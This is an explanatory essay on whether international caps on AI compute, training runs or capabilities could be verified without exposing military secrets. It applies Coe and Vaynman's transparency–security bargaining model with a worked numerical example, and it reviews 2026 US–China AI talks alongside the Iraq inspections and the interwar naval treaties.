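# Verifying limits on AI without exposing military secrets: the transparency–security tradeoff

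## What an AI cap is and why checking one exposes secrets

Arms control is any agreement between states to limit the weapons they build, keep or use. Verification is checking whether they comply. Both terms come from negotiations over warships, missiles and nuclear warheads, and in recent years researchers, company executives and some officials have begun to apply them to artificial intelligence. Some of them fear that a state with far stronger AI could coerce or defeat its rivals, while others fear that developers will build systems nobody can control. An AI cap is an agreed ceiling on a state's AI computing power, on the size of its training runs, or on what its systems can do, and it could help address either fear. As of early December 2026, no two states have agreed on one.

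A cap is of little use unless each side can tell whether the other obeys it. To check, each state needs to see something of the other's chips, buildings or software, and what it sees may help it in an arms race or a war. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019) call this a tradeoff between transparency and security, and they consider it the main impediment to arms control of every kind. They wrote about weapons, and how far their argument applies to AI is open to dispute.

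### What a cap would limit

AI chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers, buildings that supply power, cooling and fast connections between the chips. To make an AI model, a developer uses the chips to process large amounts of text, images or other data and adjust billions of numbers inside the model to improve its output. This computation is called a training run, and its size is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed.

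A rough calculation shows how these quantities hang together. One Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a real run might get 40% of that out of it. Ten thousand such chips working for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) then give

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A hundred thousand chips would reach the same total in ten days. From a state's chip count alone, one can therefore work out how large a run it could have done in a given time, but not whether it did. Analysts convert chips of different makes into H100-equivalents, or multiples of one H100, and a state's compute stock is the sum for all the AI chips it controls.

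One reason to limit AI by limiting computing power is its importance to what AI can do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls it the most important ingredient in developing frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, though Anthropic also favors US export controls on chips and so has a stake in that view. A more practical reason is that chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Inspectors cannot count algorithmic know-how, the methods, code, data recipes and experimental results that determine how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. As know-how improves, a fixed ceiling on FLOP permits ever stronger systems.

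The form of a cap determines what inspectors have to examine, and caps that target the danger more directly tend to need more intrusive checks. To verify a cap on a state's total stock of compute, inspectors have to find its data centers and count the chips in them. A cap on training runs would let a state own any number of chips but forbid any single run above, say, 10²⁶ FLOP. Counting chips cannot verify that, so inspectors need evidence of how the chips have been used. A cap on capability would forbid systems that can do certain things, such as carry out a major cyberattack unaided, regardless of how much compute went into them. Verifying it requires testing the models themselves, which are among the things the inspected state most wants to protect.

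### The puzzle of rare arms control

By Coe and Vaynman's figures, the world spent about 2.2% of its gross production, or $2.7 trillion, on its militaries in 2016. States arm because it improves their prospects in a war and so strengthens their bargaining position in disputes short of war. But two rivals could in principle both be better off if they agreed now to the settlement their arming would produce and kept the money. Scholars of war have long puzzled over why states fight when they could instead agree to the bargain that fighting will lead to. Coe and Vaynman find arming more puzzling than war, because wars are rare and states everywhere arm.

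Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating doesn't explain why states so rarely agree to limit arms. The fear is reasonable, since states do hide weapons programs, but a state can relieve it by allowing inspections. A government can't prove how hard its leaders would fight over an island, but it can show what its factories and bases contain. If it grants enough access, the other side will spot any cheating at once and can respond before the cheater gains much. An agreement can then work without trust, even if one side has aggressive plans. The expense of inspection doesn't explain much either, since inspectors and their equipment usually cost very little compared with an arms race. The remaining question is why states so seldom grant that access.

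Their explanation is that access reveals too much. In their example, inspectors visit a military base to confirm that it holds no prohibited weapons, and they find none. But they may also have learned where the fuel is, which shelters are weakest and how many aircraft are out of service. That information would help a rival attack the base or estimate the strength of the forces there. This is the transparency–security tradeoff, in which the monitoring that shows a state is complying also reveals information a rival can use against it. Anything monitoring reveals beyond whether the state is complying is called collateral information.

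For a deal to work, monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating without giving the inspecting state too large a military advantage. Where the tradeoff is severe, no deal can do both. Coe and Vaynman model these two conditions formally and test the idea on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. These rivalries produced almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

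Unilateral monitoring uses satellites, spies, intercepted messages and public sources, which give a rival some information without the inspected state's help. Cooperative monitoring uses inspections, declarations and installed sensors, which need that state's permission. A closed deal relies on unilateral monitoring alone, while an open deal adds cooperative monitoring. A closed deal reveals nothing that rivals could not already find out, but it works only where cheating can be detected without the inspected state's help.

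Cooperative monitoring can expose secrets in several ways. A team of inspectors may include spies, who recruit sources or note targets for a later strike. Flights over a country may reveal the quality of its forces as well as their number. Even a voluntary written report may let a rival infer things its drafters never meant to disclose. This last risk matters for AI because much of the monitoring under discussion would rely on data.

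Earlier research accepted that worries about espionage sometimes hindered agreements, but treated domestic politics as the critical obstacle because hawks at home would reject the deal. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block deals only because the tradeoff is usually severe, so neither government will accept monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy the other's hawks. That reply holds for hawks whom evidence could satisfy, but a faction that opposed every limit on principle could still block an agreement that met both conditions.

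Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that checking AI is much like arms control because almost everyone involved has reason to keep secrets. States fear that rivals will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies fear that competitors will learn the insights behind their lead. A single AI inspection could therefore harm both a government and a company. Harack is nonetheless hopeful, because code can check secret data and pass on only the result, whereas human inspectors remember what they see. He also warns that current commercial versions of this technology were not designed to withstand a determined great power.

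### Who is asking for limits

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warn that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then move too fast for people to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed for deliberate pacing, which they say the world lacks today, but they do not ask for a cap. One count put the number of signatories at 1,171, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave a higher figure on July 29.

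Supporters of the idea often cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, which takes up the July request, credits verification technology with extraordinary international coordination on nuclear development. In Coe and Vaynman's reading of the Cold War, however, most of the superpowers' agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor without the other's help.

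In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further than the July signatories. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies admit embedded evaluators, independent outsiders with access much like an employee's. It also proposes that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. Amodei regards the evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. An American company may well accept evaluators from a research nonprofit, but it is hard to imagine the same company giving people chosen by the Chinese government employee-like access that includes its training pipelines.

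Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, outlined US legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the speed limit would be a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help improve the next, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on December 1 that his ideas had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

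A waiting period limits time, so it is not strictly an AI cap, and Amodei's bill would bind companies under American law. But a waiting period between states would raise the same difficulty, because a rival confirming it would have to know when a model finished training and what work it did afterwards.

### Where US–China talks stand

The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that former US officials defended the talks in July by saying they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This reasoning is in line with Coe and Vaynman's. Chinese officials can read it too, which gives them a reason to say less.

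On September 25, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the meeting, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the two sides to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, but warned against expecting a treaty. President Trump said at the time of the visit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Straits Times story on a November 10 speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In the speech, Bessent said he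 expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

The chip dispute continued alongside the talks. On November 16 the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On November 20 Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which also reported that they would next meet in mid-December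 at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of these reported agreements limits chips, training runs or capabilities, and none provides for inspection. An incident channel needs no inspection, because each government chooses what to tell the other. But to check the promise about military decisions, a state would have to inspect its rival's command systems, which no military is likely to allow.

### What someone judging a cap has to ask

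Suppose the two governments began drafting a cap. Could any level of monitoring catch cheating and still leave the inspected state secure? How did states handle this tradeoff with earlier weapons? Is AI too widespread to inspect, given that banks and hospitals use it as well as armies? How large a violation must the monitoring detect, and how soon?

The next questions are about secrets. What would a rival learn from a count of chips and data centers, and what more would it learn from inspecting a training run? Which of the two states would lose more from these disclosures? Could the parties report only that someone has crossed a threshold, or check a computation without seeing its contents, and what would still leak if they did? Who should receive the data, and how much uncertainty can each side accept? Without those answers, no one can say whether a particular cap is safe to verify.

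## Testing whether any level of monitoring suits both sides

Coe and Vaynman derive their two conditions for a deal, enough detection and not too much exposure, from a model of two states that bargain repeatedly. Whether any level of monitoring meets both conditions depends on what each state stands to gain from cheating, conflict and keeping to the deal.

State A does the monitoring and state B may arm. In every round they divide a value of 1, which stands for the territory, influence or other stakes in dispute. A gain one round later counts for only δ times as much as a gain now, with δ somewhat below 1. All the rounds together are therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1−δ). A round runs as follows:

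1. A either acts against B or offers a division of that round's value. Acting can mean war, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms buildup of A's own, and it ends the game in costly conflict.
2. B chooses whether to open itself to cooperative monitoring, then accepts the offer or rejects it. Rejection also ends in conflict.
3. If B has accepted, it may secretly invest in arming. This costs k and succeeds with probability λ.
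4. If the investment succeeds, B is newly armed and A learns of it at once, because B has every reason to show its new strength. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, and B can try again in the next round.

Under an AI cap, investing might mean equipping an undeclared data center or starting a forbidden training run. A detects the investment with probability τ_c if B is closed and A has only unilateral monitoring, and with the higher probability τ_o if B is open.

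W is the value of conflict to each state. If B is closed, A gets W_c^A and B gets W_c^B. If B is open, they get W_o^A and W_o^B, and if B is newly armed, they get W_n^A and W_n^B. Arming helps B in a conflict and hurts A. Opening up never hurts A or helps B in a conflict, so W_o^A ≥ W_c^A and W_o^B ≤ W_c^B. This assumption represents the transparency–security tradeoff in the model. Conflict always destroys something, so the two states' values add up to less than 1/(1−δ).

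Without a deal, B invests whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost, or k < δλ(W_n^B − W_c^B). A then either starts a conflict or tolerates B's arming, and both outcomes waste value that the two could have shared. B also stays closed, because openness would weaken it in a conflict and A would then offer it less. Coe and Vaynman show in their appendix that B doesn't stay closed to hide its arming, which A expects anyway.

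### The floor: enough monitoring to deter cheating

In a deal, B promises not to arm, and A rewards it with a better division than it would otherwise get. If A catches B cheating, the reward ends and A punishes B. V_p^A and V_p^B are what the two states get after that. The surplus S is the value the deal saves, or 1/(1−δ) − V_p^A − V_p^B. B keeps its promise only if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W_n^B − V_p^B).

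The right side is B's expected gain from investing, before counting any reward it loses from A. With probability λ the investment works and B gets W_n^B instead of V_p^B, and B pays k either way. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by investing. S is the largest reward A can offer, since A would abandon a deal that left it with less than V_p^A. B loses this reward if the investment succeeds and so becomes known (probability λ), or if it fails and A detects it (probability τ(1−λ)).

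For given stakes, the inequality sets a minimum value of τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. They state in Corollary 1 that a closed deal will occur if and only if unilateral monitoring meets this requirement. The requirement is higher if B can arm quickly or would gain a lot by arming. A state allowed a hundred nuclear weapons, for example, needs less monitoring than one allowed none, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less.

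### The ceiling: monitoring the inspected state can afford

If A's satellites and spies fall short of the floor, B can make up the difference by letting inspectors in. The anti-cheating condition keeps its form, with τ_o in place of τ_c. But A may now know enough to do better in a conflict, and it will exploit that knowledge unless the deal gives it at least W_o^A. B has another way out as well. It can expel the inspectors, give up the deal and try to arm. The security condition in Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 3 is

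1 + δW_o^A − k + δ[λW_n^B + (1−λ)V_c^B] ≤ 1/(1−δ).

The term δW_o^A is what A would get by turning on B in the next round, after seeing inside. The terms from −k onward are what B would get by closing and investing, where B becomes newly armed with probability λ and otherwise gets V_c^B, its value without a deal. The 1 is the payoff from the current round, which the two states divide before either can back out. If the left side exceeds the right, no division of the total can keep both states in the deal.

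More openness raises W_o^A, so this condition sets a maximum for τ_o. Coe and Vaynman call this ceiling the security requirement. By their Corollary 3, when unilateral monitoring is too weak for a closed deal, an open deal exists if and only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling.

How fast W_o^A rises depends on how much access inspectors need for a given chance of detection, and on which other secrets are near whatever is being limited. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, and they produce material slowly. Weaponization is quick and small in scale, could happen on many military bases, and looks much like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to far more sensitive places to be equally sure.

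B's right to leave matters for AI because a state could expel inspectors and start a large training run the same week. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares AI agreements by how much the first state to quit would improve its chance of winning the race. It concludes that agreements based on verification are likely to be more stable, even though they are easy to quit, because a defector would struggle to build a large lead, provided the monitoring works.

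### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. With δ = 0.9, all the rounds together are worth 10. B's investment costs k = 0.34 and succeeds with probability λ = 0.2. While B is closed, conflict is worth 5 to A and 4 to B. Once B is newly armed, conflict is worth 1 to A and 8 to B. On its own, A detects one failed attempt in ten.

Without a deal, B would invest, because 0.34 is less than 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 4) = 0.72. If A tolerated this, B's repeated attempts would use up an expected 0.34/0.28 ≈ 1.21, leaving about 8.79 for the two to share. Conflict gives them 5 + 4 = 9, so A chooses conflict. A deal would save 1 compared with conflict, and this saving is S.

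For a closed deal, the anti-cheating condition is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) ≥ 0.72 − 0.34, which simplifies to τ ≥ 0.28. A's unilateral detection rate is only 0.1, so B would have to allow more monitoring.

Now suppose that each unit of added detection shifts s units of conflict value from B to A. Then W_o^A = 5 + s(τ − 0.1) and W_o^B = 4 − s(τ − 0.1), and s measures how severe the tradeoff is. For s below 4 the two conditions become

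τ ≥ (0.20 − 0.018s)/(0.72 − 0.18s) and τ ≤ 0.1 + 0.578/s.

| Severity s | Floor on τ | Ceiling on τ | Does a deal exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | none | yes |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.68 | yes, for any τ in between |
| about 1.8 | 0.42 | 0.42 | only just |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.29 | no |

At τ = 0.5, whether a deal is possible depends on s. With s = 1, A could get 5.4 from conflict and won't accept less from a deal, while B will cheat unless it gets about 4.44. Together they need 9.84 out of 10, so a deal is possible with only 0.16 to spare. With s = 3, A needs at least 6.2, and B could expect about 4.42 by closing and taking its one-in-five chance of arming. These add up to 10.62, so no division of the 10 can satisfy both.

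Leaks raise the floor on monitoring as well as lowering the ceiling. As A learns more, it demands a larger share, which leaves less to reward B with, while the prize for arming stays at 8. Monitoring B more closely therefore increases the amount of monitoring needed to keep it from arming.

At the floor of 0.34, cheating stops being worthwhile for B, but if B cheated anyway, it would often get away with it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds the same in a model of a pause between two AI powers. In its main example, a 32% chance of discovering a secret advance in time is enough to deter it, but an advance that went ahead anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that doubts its rival will act sensibly will therefore want a higher figure than the floor.

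### Why a deal always exists when nothing leaks

When s = 0, the ceiling disappears. By Corollary 2, a deal is then always made at some level of monitoring short of perfect, no matter how strongly B is tempted to cheat. This is surprising because a weapon that is quick to build and decisive in war would seem impossible to control.

Coe and Vaynman start by assuming perfect monitoring. Suppose B can arm quickly and A can respond only slowly. If B cheats, A knows immediately but is still slow to respond. Without a deal, B would also arm quickly and A would respond just as slowly, so the deal leaves A no worse off militarily. As long as B complies, both sides avoid arming and conflict. Because B strictly gains from the deal, detection can even be somewhat less than certain.

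In the example, increasing the value of being newly armed from 8 to 9.9, so that B would win nearly everything, raises the floor from 0.28 to 0.75. B can still meet that floor by opening up, which does it no harm when s = 0.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes two situations in which monitoring AI would involve no tradeoff between transparency and security. In the first, the monitoring method shows compliance and nothing else, which some cryptographic methods aim to achieve. In the second, the rival's intelligence agencies already know everything an inspection might reveal, which is of little help to a state that still has secrets to protect.

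The value of s for a given monitoring method can also change. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and points out that better analysis software finds more violations in the same data but also extracts more collateral information from it, including from records that a rival stored years earlier. A technical advance that raises τ may therefore raise s too.

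### Which assumptions matter most

Corollary 2 depends on its assumptions, several of which fit AI poorly. Changing the example's numbers one at a time gives a rough idea of how much this matters.

| Change to the example | Floor if nothing leaks | Highest s at which a deal exists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 1.8 |
| B arms faster (λ = 0.3) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Arming is nearly decisive (newly armed B gets 9.9) | 0.75 | 0.28 |
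| Investing costs B nothing (k = 0) | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Conflict carries a 2% chance of ruin for both | 0.18 | 3.2 |

Each of the three unfavorable changes leaves a deal possible in principle but cuts the leakage it can survive by more than four-fifths.

#### The speed of cheating and of the response

Coe and Vaynman assume that rounds are short, so that B is unlikely to succeed in any single one, and their proofs of Corollaries 1 and 2 take k and λ to be arbitrarily small. With larger values, the corollaries do not always hold. In the example, even with no leaks and certain detection, a deal fails once λ exceeds about 0.344. B then has more than a one-in-three chance of finishing before A can act.

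A round lasts as long as A needs to notice cheating and act on it, so a slow bureaucracy on A's side raises λ just as a fast cheater does. Harack and colleagues similarly note that δ moves closer to 1 as states recognize and answer violations faster. Daley describes the case that matters most for AI, in which monitors discover a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied. Monitoring then reveals the violation but gives no advance warning of it.

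In Gan's illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. After both have honored a pause for a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it has more chips to cheat with, even though neither side's AI has improved. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months from the start. Between rivals of equal capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so a deal can work only if a small lead isn't worth much. Gan counts the expense of monitoring but leaves out the secrets that monitoring reveals, so the real limits would be tighter.

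Such growth also undermines the premise that A can respond as fast under a deal as without one. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, an essay by a co-author of a scenario in which the United States and China pause frontier AI, calls the chips built up during a deal "dry tinder". If the deal collapses, the race resumes with far more compute than before, and a response that would once have taken A a year may come too late. The essay reports an estimated chance of about 50% that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. It proposes putting new American data centers in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, so that if the deal failed, each country would destroy its own chips rather than let the other seize them. Neither government seems likely to agree to that.

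The premise can also fail if a state that keeps to a cap loses the engineers, suppliers and half-built sites it would need to catch up. Coe and Vaynman's result holds only if A keeps these in reserve, at some cost.

B faces a similar problem with leaks. In the model, B regains its original prospects in a conflict once it shuts inspectors out. That is plausible for an air base, because the aircraft can be moved. But algorithmic know-how doesn't become secret again when the inspectors leave, so B would have to weigh that loss before admitting anyone.

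#### False alarms and the price of restraint

In the model, A never receives a signal of cheating when B is innocent. Coe and Vaynman note that a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change their results qualitatively, though a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain. Even a modest rate has a large effect in the example. If an innocent B sets off an alarm in 5% of rounds and every alarm ends the deal, the expected surplus drops from 1 to about 0.69, and the floor without leaks rises from 0.28 to 0.58.

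Some false alarms seem likely with AI. Harack and colleagues observe that it is very difficult to tell reliably what kind of work chips are doing, even with extensive data on how they are running. The parties could save many deals from needless collapse by investigating an alarm before acting on it, but an investigation requires still more access.

Coe and Vaynman also treat arming as a pure cost, which fits tanks better than AI chips. A company that builds a data center expects to earn money from it, and a state that exceeds a cap may gain medicines and economic growth along with military power. In the example, if investing costs B nothing, the floor rises to 0.75. If it earns B 0.2 a round, no deal can be sustained, even with certain detection and no leaks. States that kept to the cap would also forgo some of those benefits, which shrinks the surplus. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a note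 that their model doesn't capture limits that restrict valuable civilian activity.

#### When both sides can arm

So far, A only watches and B only arms. Under a mutual AI cap, each state does both, and Coe and Vaynman's appendix extends the model to that case. The same results broadly hold, but the surplus must now be large enough to reward both states for complying. For a closed deal, the reward each state needs is its temptation divided by its chance of being found out, and the two rewards together cannot exceed δS. If A in the example could arm at the same cost and speed as B, and for the same gain, the floor without leaks would rise from 0.28 to about 0.81 for both.

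An open deal exists if and only if the tradeoff is mild enough for both states. A state that could host inspectors at little risk will still not get such a deal if its rival can't do the same.

#### A lead that one side would rather race for

Daley raises a more basic difficulty. If a large enough lead in AI would be lasting and decisive, the state that expects to win that lead has no reason to join a monitoring scheme that would help its rival keep up. By Coe and Vaynman's logic, the rival could concede now whatever the leading state would win by racing. But the rival would have to accept subordination in advance, and the two states would have to agree on who would win.

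Coe and Vaynman assume such agreement, since everything in their model except B's secret investment is common knowledge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt it for AI. AI can't be counted like missiles, measurements of its capabilities are imprecise, and two states might go to war each believing it would probably win. In the example, if B thought conflict was worth 6 to it instead of 4, the two states would together want at least 11 when there are only 10 to divide, and no amount of monitoring of B's arming would make a division acceptable to both. Inspections might correct B's optimism or A's, but only by exposing the military strength that the ceiling is meant to protect.

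Whether any lead would be decisive is disputed. Rendall and colleagues report the fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could find an enemy's missile submarines or build a leakproof missile defense. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and others who expect espionage to soon erase any advantage. The answer affects how much monitoring a government can accept, as well as a leader's willingness to join. In the example, s can be at most 0.28 when arming is nearly decisive, so the more a government believes in a decisive lead, the less it can let monitors see.

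*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models states that race to deploy human-level AI even though they expect a net loss, because being second would be worse. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. That conclusion applies to promises with nothing to back them. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the payoffs do change, because A rewards compliance and withdraws the reward when it detects cheating.

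The danger of losing control of AI can make a deal easier to reach. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or to pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two are nearly level and fear losing control less than coming second, racing is the only stable outcome. If they fear losing control enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. Monitoring can help most between these two cases, where both states would like a joint pause but fear that the other will exploit it.

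The same effect appears in the last row of the table. A 2% chance that conflict, which includes an all-out arms race, would ruin both states raises the surplus and lowers the floor to 0.18. But the danger also weakens the threat of conflict that enforces a deal. Once the chance of ruin passes about 2.4%, A would rather let B arm than start a conflict, and B knows it. With an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader in Gan's model would rather keep waiting than respond to a rival's secret advance, so no amount of monitoring can deter one. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made a race survivable enough.

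## Reading the record of past arms negotiations

The model shows how exposed secrets could block a deal. To see whether they often have, Coe and Vaynman study Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War, which they chose because the periods, weapons and governments differ so widely. In each setting they ask what officials at the time believed about the temptation to cheat, how much a rival could see from outside, and what inspectors would learn from inside.

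Coe and Vaynman's figure of almost 40% of all arming comes from a dataset of inflation-adjusted national military spending. It measures what the rivals spent, not how much of that spending a workable deal would have prevented. Coe and Vaynman also call the Cold War arms race the most expensive in history, so that rivalry probably makes up most of the 40%.

A few chosen cases can show that leaders worried about exposing secrets and acted on that worry. They are weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because rivals who never opened talks left no negotiating record. A historian who knows that two states signed a treaty may also reason circularly, judging the tradeoff mild because they signed. The best protection against this is evidence from before the outcome. In 1951, for example, the CIA called the aims of limiting American risk and forcing Soviet disclosure "largely contradictory"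 in an estimate quoted by Coe and Vaynman.

### Iraq and the UN inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council barred Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. It made sanctions relief depend on cooperation with inspectors. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected the chemical, biological and missile programs, while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the nuclear program.

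The inspectors were looking for things that are easy to hide, such as leftover stocks, documents, and laboratories that could restart the work. Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear program before the war, and it kept most of its biological weapons program secret until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil defected. Satellites and spies were not enough to find what Iraq was hiding. US intelligence agencies concluded as late as 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons, but Coe and Vaynman note that the agencies relied almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq had hidden its programs so well, failing to find evidence of them did little to show that they had ended.

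Inspections thorough enough to settle whether Iraq was hiding weapons programs would have had to include Saddam's palaces, which were numerous, big enough to hold weapons work, and also his homes. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and protecting Saddam. Anyone who mapped a palace or interviewed the office's staff would have learned something that could help an attacker reach him, at a time when the United States was covertly helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. In recordings that American-led forces captured after the 2003 invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. According to Coe and Vaynman, almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind.

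Iraq had grounds for suspecting the UNSCOM inspectors. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that US officials acknowledged in January 1999 that they had received intelligence from the inspectors. The officials called it a byproduct of the search for weapons and denied that it was part of an effort to overthrow Saddam. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, the United States passed UNSCOM's leaders the intercepted messages relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard its weapons and its regime.

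Two months later, the Washington Post reported that American technicians had installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras and had hidden antennas in it that picked up transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarizes the story. According to CBS News, former inspector Scott Ritter claimed that nine CIA officials were in Iraq with an inspection team during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organized it, though he did not offer proof of everything he alleged. The tradeoff exists even if Ritter was wrong, because the messages that Washington admitted keeping were already collateral information about the forces protecting Saddam.

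No lasting agreement on inspections emerged. Iraq announced in August 1998 that it would stop cooperating, and American leaders took its refusal to give inspectors access as a sign of guilt. The United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that did not exist. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, established their absence at modest cost, so sufficient access was at least physically possible.

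Other scholars of Iraqi decisions put less weight on exposed secrets. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter that draws on the captured recordings, argues that Saddam's main problem was that he saw no way to get the sanctions lifted. Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons soon after the war and then admitted only what it thought the inspectors already knew, because it expected any fresh admission to bring more punishment. Kamil's defection forced it to reveal much more, which did make the inspectors and Western governments more suspicious. Saddam told his advisers that the choice was between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them. On this account, fear for the regime's safety mattered mainly in the later 1990s, especially after Congress and President Clinton openly made Saddam's removal American policy in 1998. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes the same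 bind and adds that the leadership had trouble controlling its own subordinates.

These accounts show why it matters that, in Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state rewards compliance because it gains from the deal. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. A government that expects no reward has little reason to admit inspectors, even if they would learn nothing of value beyond whether it is complying. Evidence from the late 1990s still supports the model fairly well, but Iraq's earlier evasions probably had more to do with sanctions.

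### Battleships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of the great powers' large warships. Neither provided for inspection. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship before long. It knew that a rival's ship might slightly exceed the permitted tonnage unnoticed, but thought that a small excess would matter little and a large one would be obvious. The treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, until political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon them.

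The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Such limits were difficult because the danger depended on what a country could mobilize. A state with conscription could quickly expand its army from trained civilians, and a factory that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. Counting the soldiers and aircraft already in service would reveal little about this capacity, so inspectors would have needed access to factories, depots and reserves. Britain feared that inspections would show how weak it was, and the United States did not want Japan to learn about its defenses in the Philippines.

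Coe and Vaynman believe that inspection could have verified limits on land and air forces, because the Allies had supervised German disarmament after 1919 and both Britain and France thought the supervision worked. Keiger (2006) is much less impressed. He compares those inspectors with UNSCOM and finds that both lacked independent intelligence, met defiance, and lasted barely seven years. If he is right, even very intrusive inspection might not have caught enough cheating, and limits on armies would then have failed whether or not the inspectors exposed military secrets.

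The contrast between ships and armies is still the best comparison in the study. It involves the same governments in the same years, so neither ideology nor the general state of relations can explain it. Coe and Vaynman also considered whether the powers were trying to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. The delegates argued about this, but each state tended to call the weapons it relied on defensive, and there is little sign in the records that the distinction affected the outcome. Cost is harder to rule out, since battleships were extremely expensive, which gave finance ministries a particular reason to want fewer of them.

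### The missile freeze and SALT I

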